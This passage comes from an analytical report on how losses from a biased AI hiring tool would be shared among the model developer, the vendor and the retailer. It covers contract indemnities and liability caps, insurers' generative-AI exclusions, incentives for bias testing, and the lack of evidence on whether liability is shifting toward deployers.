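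The promise Anthropic requires from customers is narrower than OpenAI's and covers claims related to the customer's data or to forbidden uses. The applicants' CVs are data the vendor supplied, so Anthropic could try to invoke the promise, but the vendor would answer that the fault was in the model.

Limits on use can have the same effect. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy barred customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review. If the retailer let the tool reject applicants automatically, the vendor could be in breach of a contract the retailer had never seen.

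These terms are fairly typical of the industry. According to March 2025 figures from the contract data company TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, which stateofai.pages.dev reproduces, 88% of AI vendors cap their liability. Only 33% promise to cover customers against intellectual property claims, and 17% of contracts guarantee the product matches its documentation. But published terms mainly bind customers too small to negotiate, and a large bank may get a higher cap.

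### Insurers' exclusions

The vendor's ability to pay matters as much as its contract. If it has €500,000 in assets and no insurance, and recovers the full €60,000 from the developer, applicants who sued only the vendor would receive

$$\frac{€560{,}000}{€2{,}000{,}000} = 28\%$$

of their losses, and the vendor would be bankrupt.

Some insurers have become wary of covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. There is no good public count of policies with these exclusions.

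Verisk's exclusions would probably make little difference to the hiring case, because general liability policies usually exclude employment disputes. The retailer would claim on its employment practices policy and the vendor on its policy for professional mistakes, so an exclusion like Berkley's would matter much more. If ordinary insurers withdraw, specialist cover that depends on a certificate such as AIUC-1 could become more attractive. A vendor might then need the certificate to get insurance, even though it gives little protection in court.

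### Who should bear the loss

A liability cap weakens a developer's reason to prevent harm. Suppose 100 vendors build hiring tools on the same model, and each has a 5% chance a year of causing a €2 million loss. The expected loss is €10 million a year, of which the developer would pay at most €300,000. A better test for age bias would cost the developer €1 million a year and halve the losses. Total losses would fall by €5 million, but the developer's share would fall by only €150,000, so liability gives it no financial reason to run the test.

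The vendors could pay for the test themselves at €10,000 each, and each would save €48,500 a year in expected losses. But a vendor would do better still if the other 99 paid and it didn't. Many vendors also won't know the model has a problem, because the developer doesn't have to tell them how it looked for bias.

On the other hand, the retailer writes the job description, sets the cut-off score, and decides whether anyone reads the applications the tool ranks low, and the developer sees none of this. If the developer had to pay the whole €2 million whatever the retailer did, the retailer would have less reason to be careful. The developer might also forbid hiring uses, or charge every customer more to cover the few who misuse the model.

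Large buyers can partly make up for a low cap. A bank that spends €20 million a year on a model can demand the age bias test as a condition of its contract, and small vendors also benefit once the developer fixes any bias the test finds. This works only when the bank cares about the same risk as the small vendors. Under its agreement, OpenAI gives customers a copy of its security audit once a year on request, but the agreement has no similar provision for tests of hiring bias.

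The best arrangement would probably make each company pay for the faults it could have found more cheaply than the others could. The developer would pay for bias in the model, the vendor for failing to test the tool, and the retailer for how it used the results. Courts can only divide liability this way if they can tell the faults apart, which requires logs and test results from all three companies. A retailer that deletes its logs after six months may have little evidence left to give the court.

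### Has the loss really shifted?

Certification and contracts would have caused a harmful shift in liability if deployers were bearing a growing share of losses while developers did no more to prevent them. Both conditions are necessary, because if deployers paid more but developers also tested more, the increase in payments might only reflect wider use of AI.

The contracts show that developers have tried to limit what they pay, but software companies capped their liability long before they sold AI. To show that losses are shifting to deployers, researchers would need to know who paid for actual losses in several successive years, and no such figures appear to exist. Some recent legal changes may also shift losses towards developers. The Workday case could move losses from employers to vendors, and the Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim from the maker of a faulty component.

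The evidence on developers' practice is also thin. Published scores of their safety work show little sign of improvement since the EU's code of practice, but those scores mostly concern catastrophic risks, so they can't show whether developers test more or less for bias in hiring. So far, the evidence establishes neither part of the test.

Some of the missing figures should appear eventually. The Product Liability Directive requires a public database of appeal court judgments, and the Commission's review of the law, due by 9 December 2030, must consider whether companies can get insurance. Neither the database nor the review will cover most discrimination claims. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms also require arbitration for disputes with business customers, so if the Toronto company tried to recover its €1.94 million, the public might never learn who paid.
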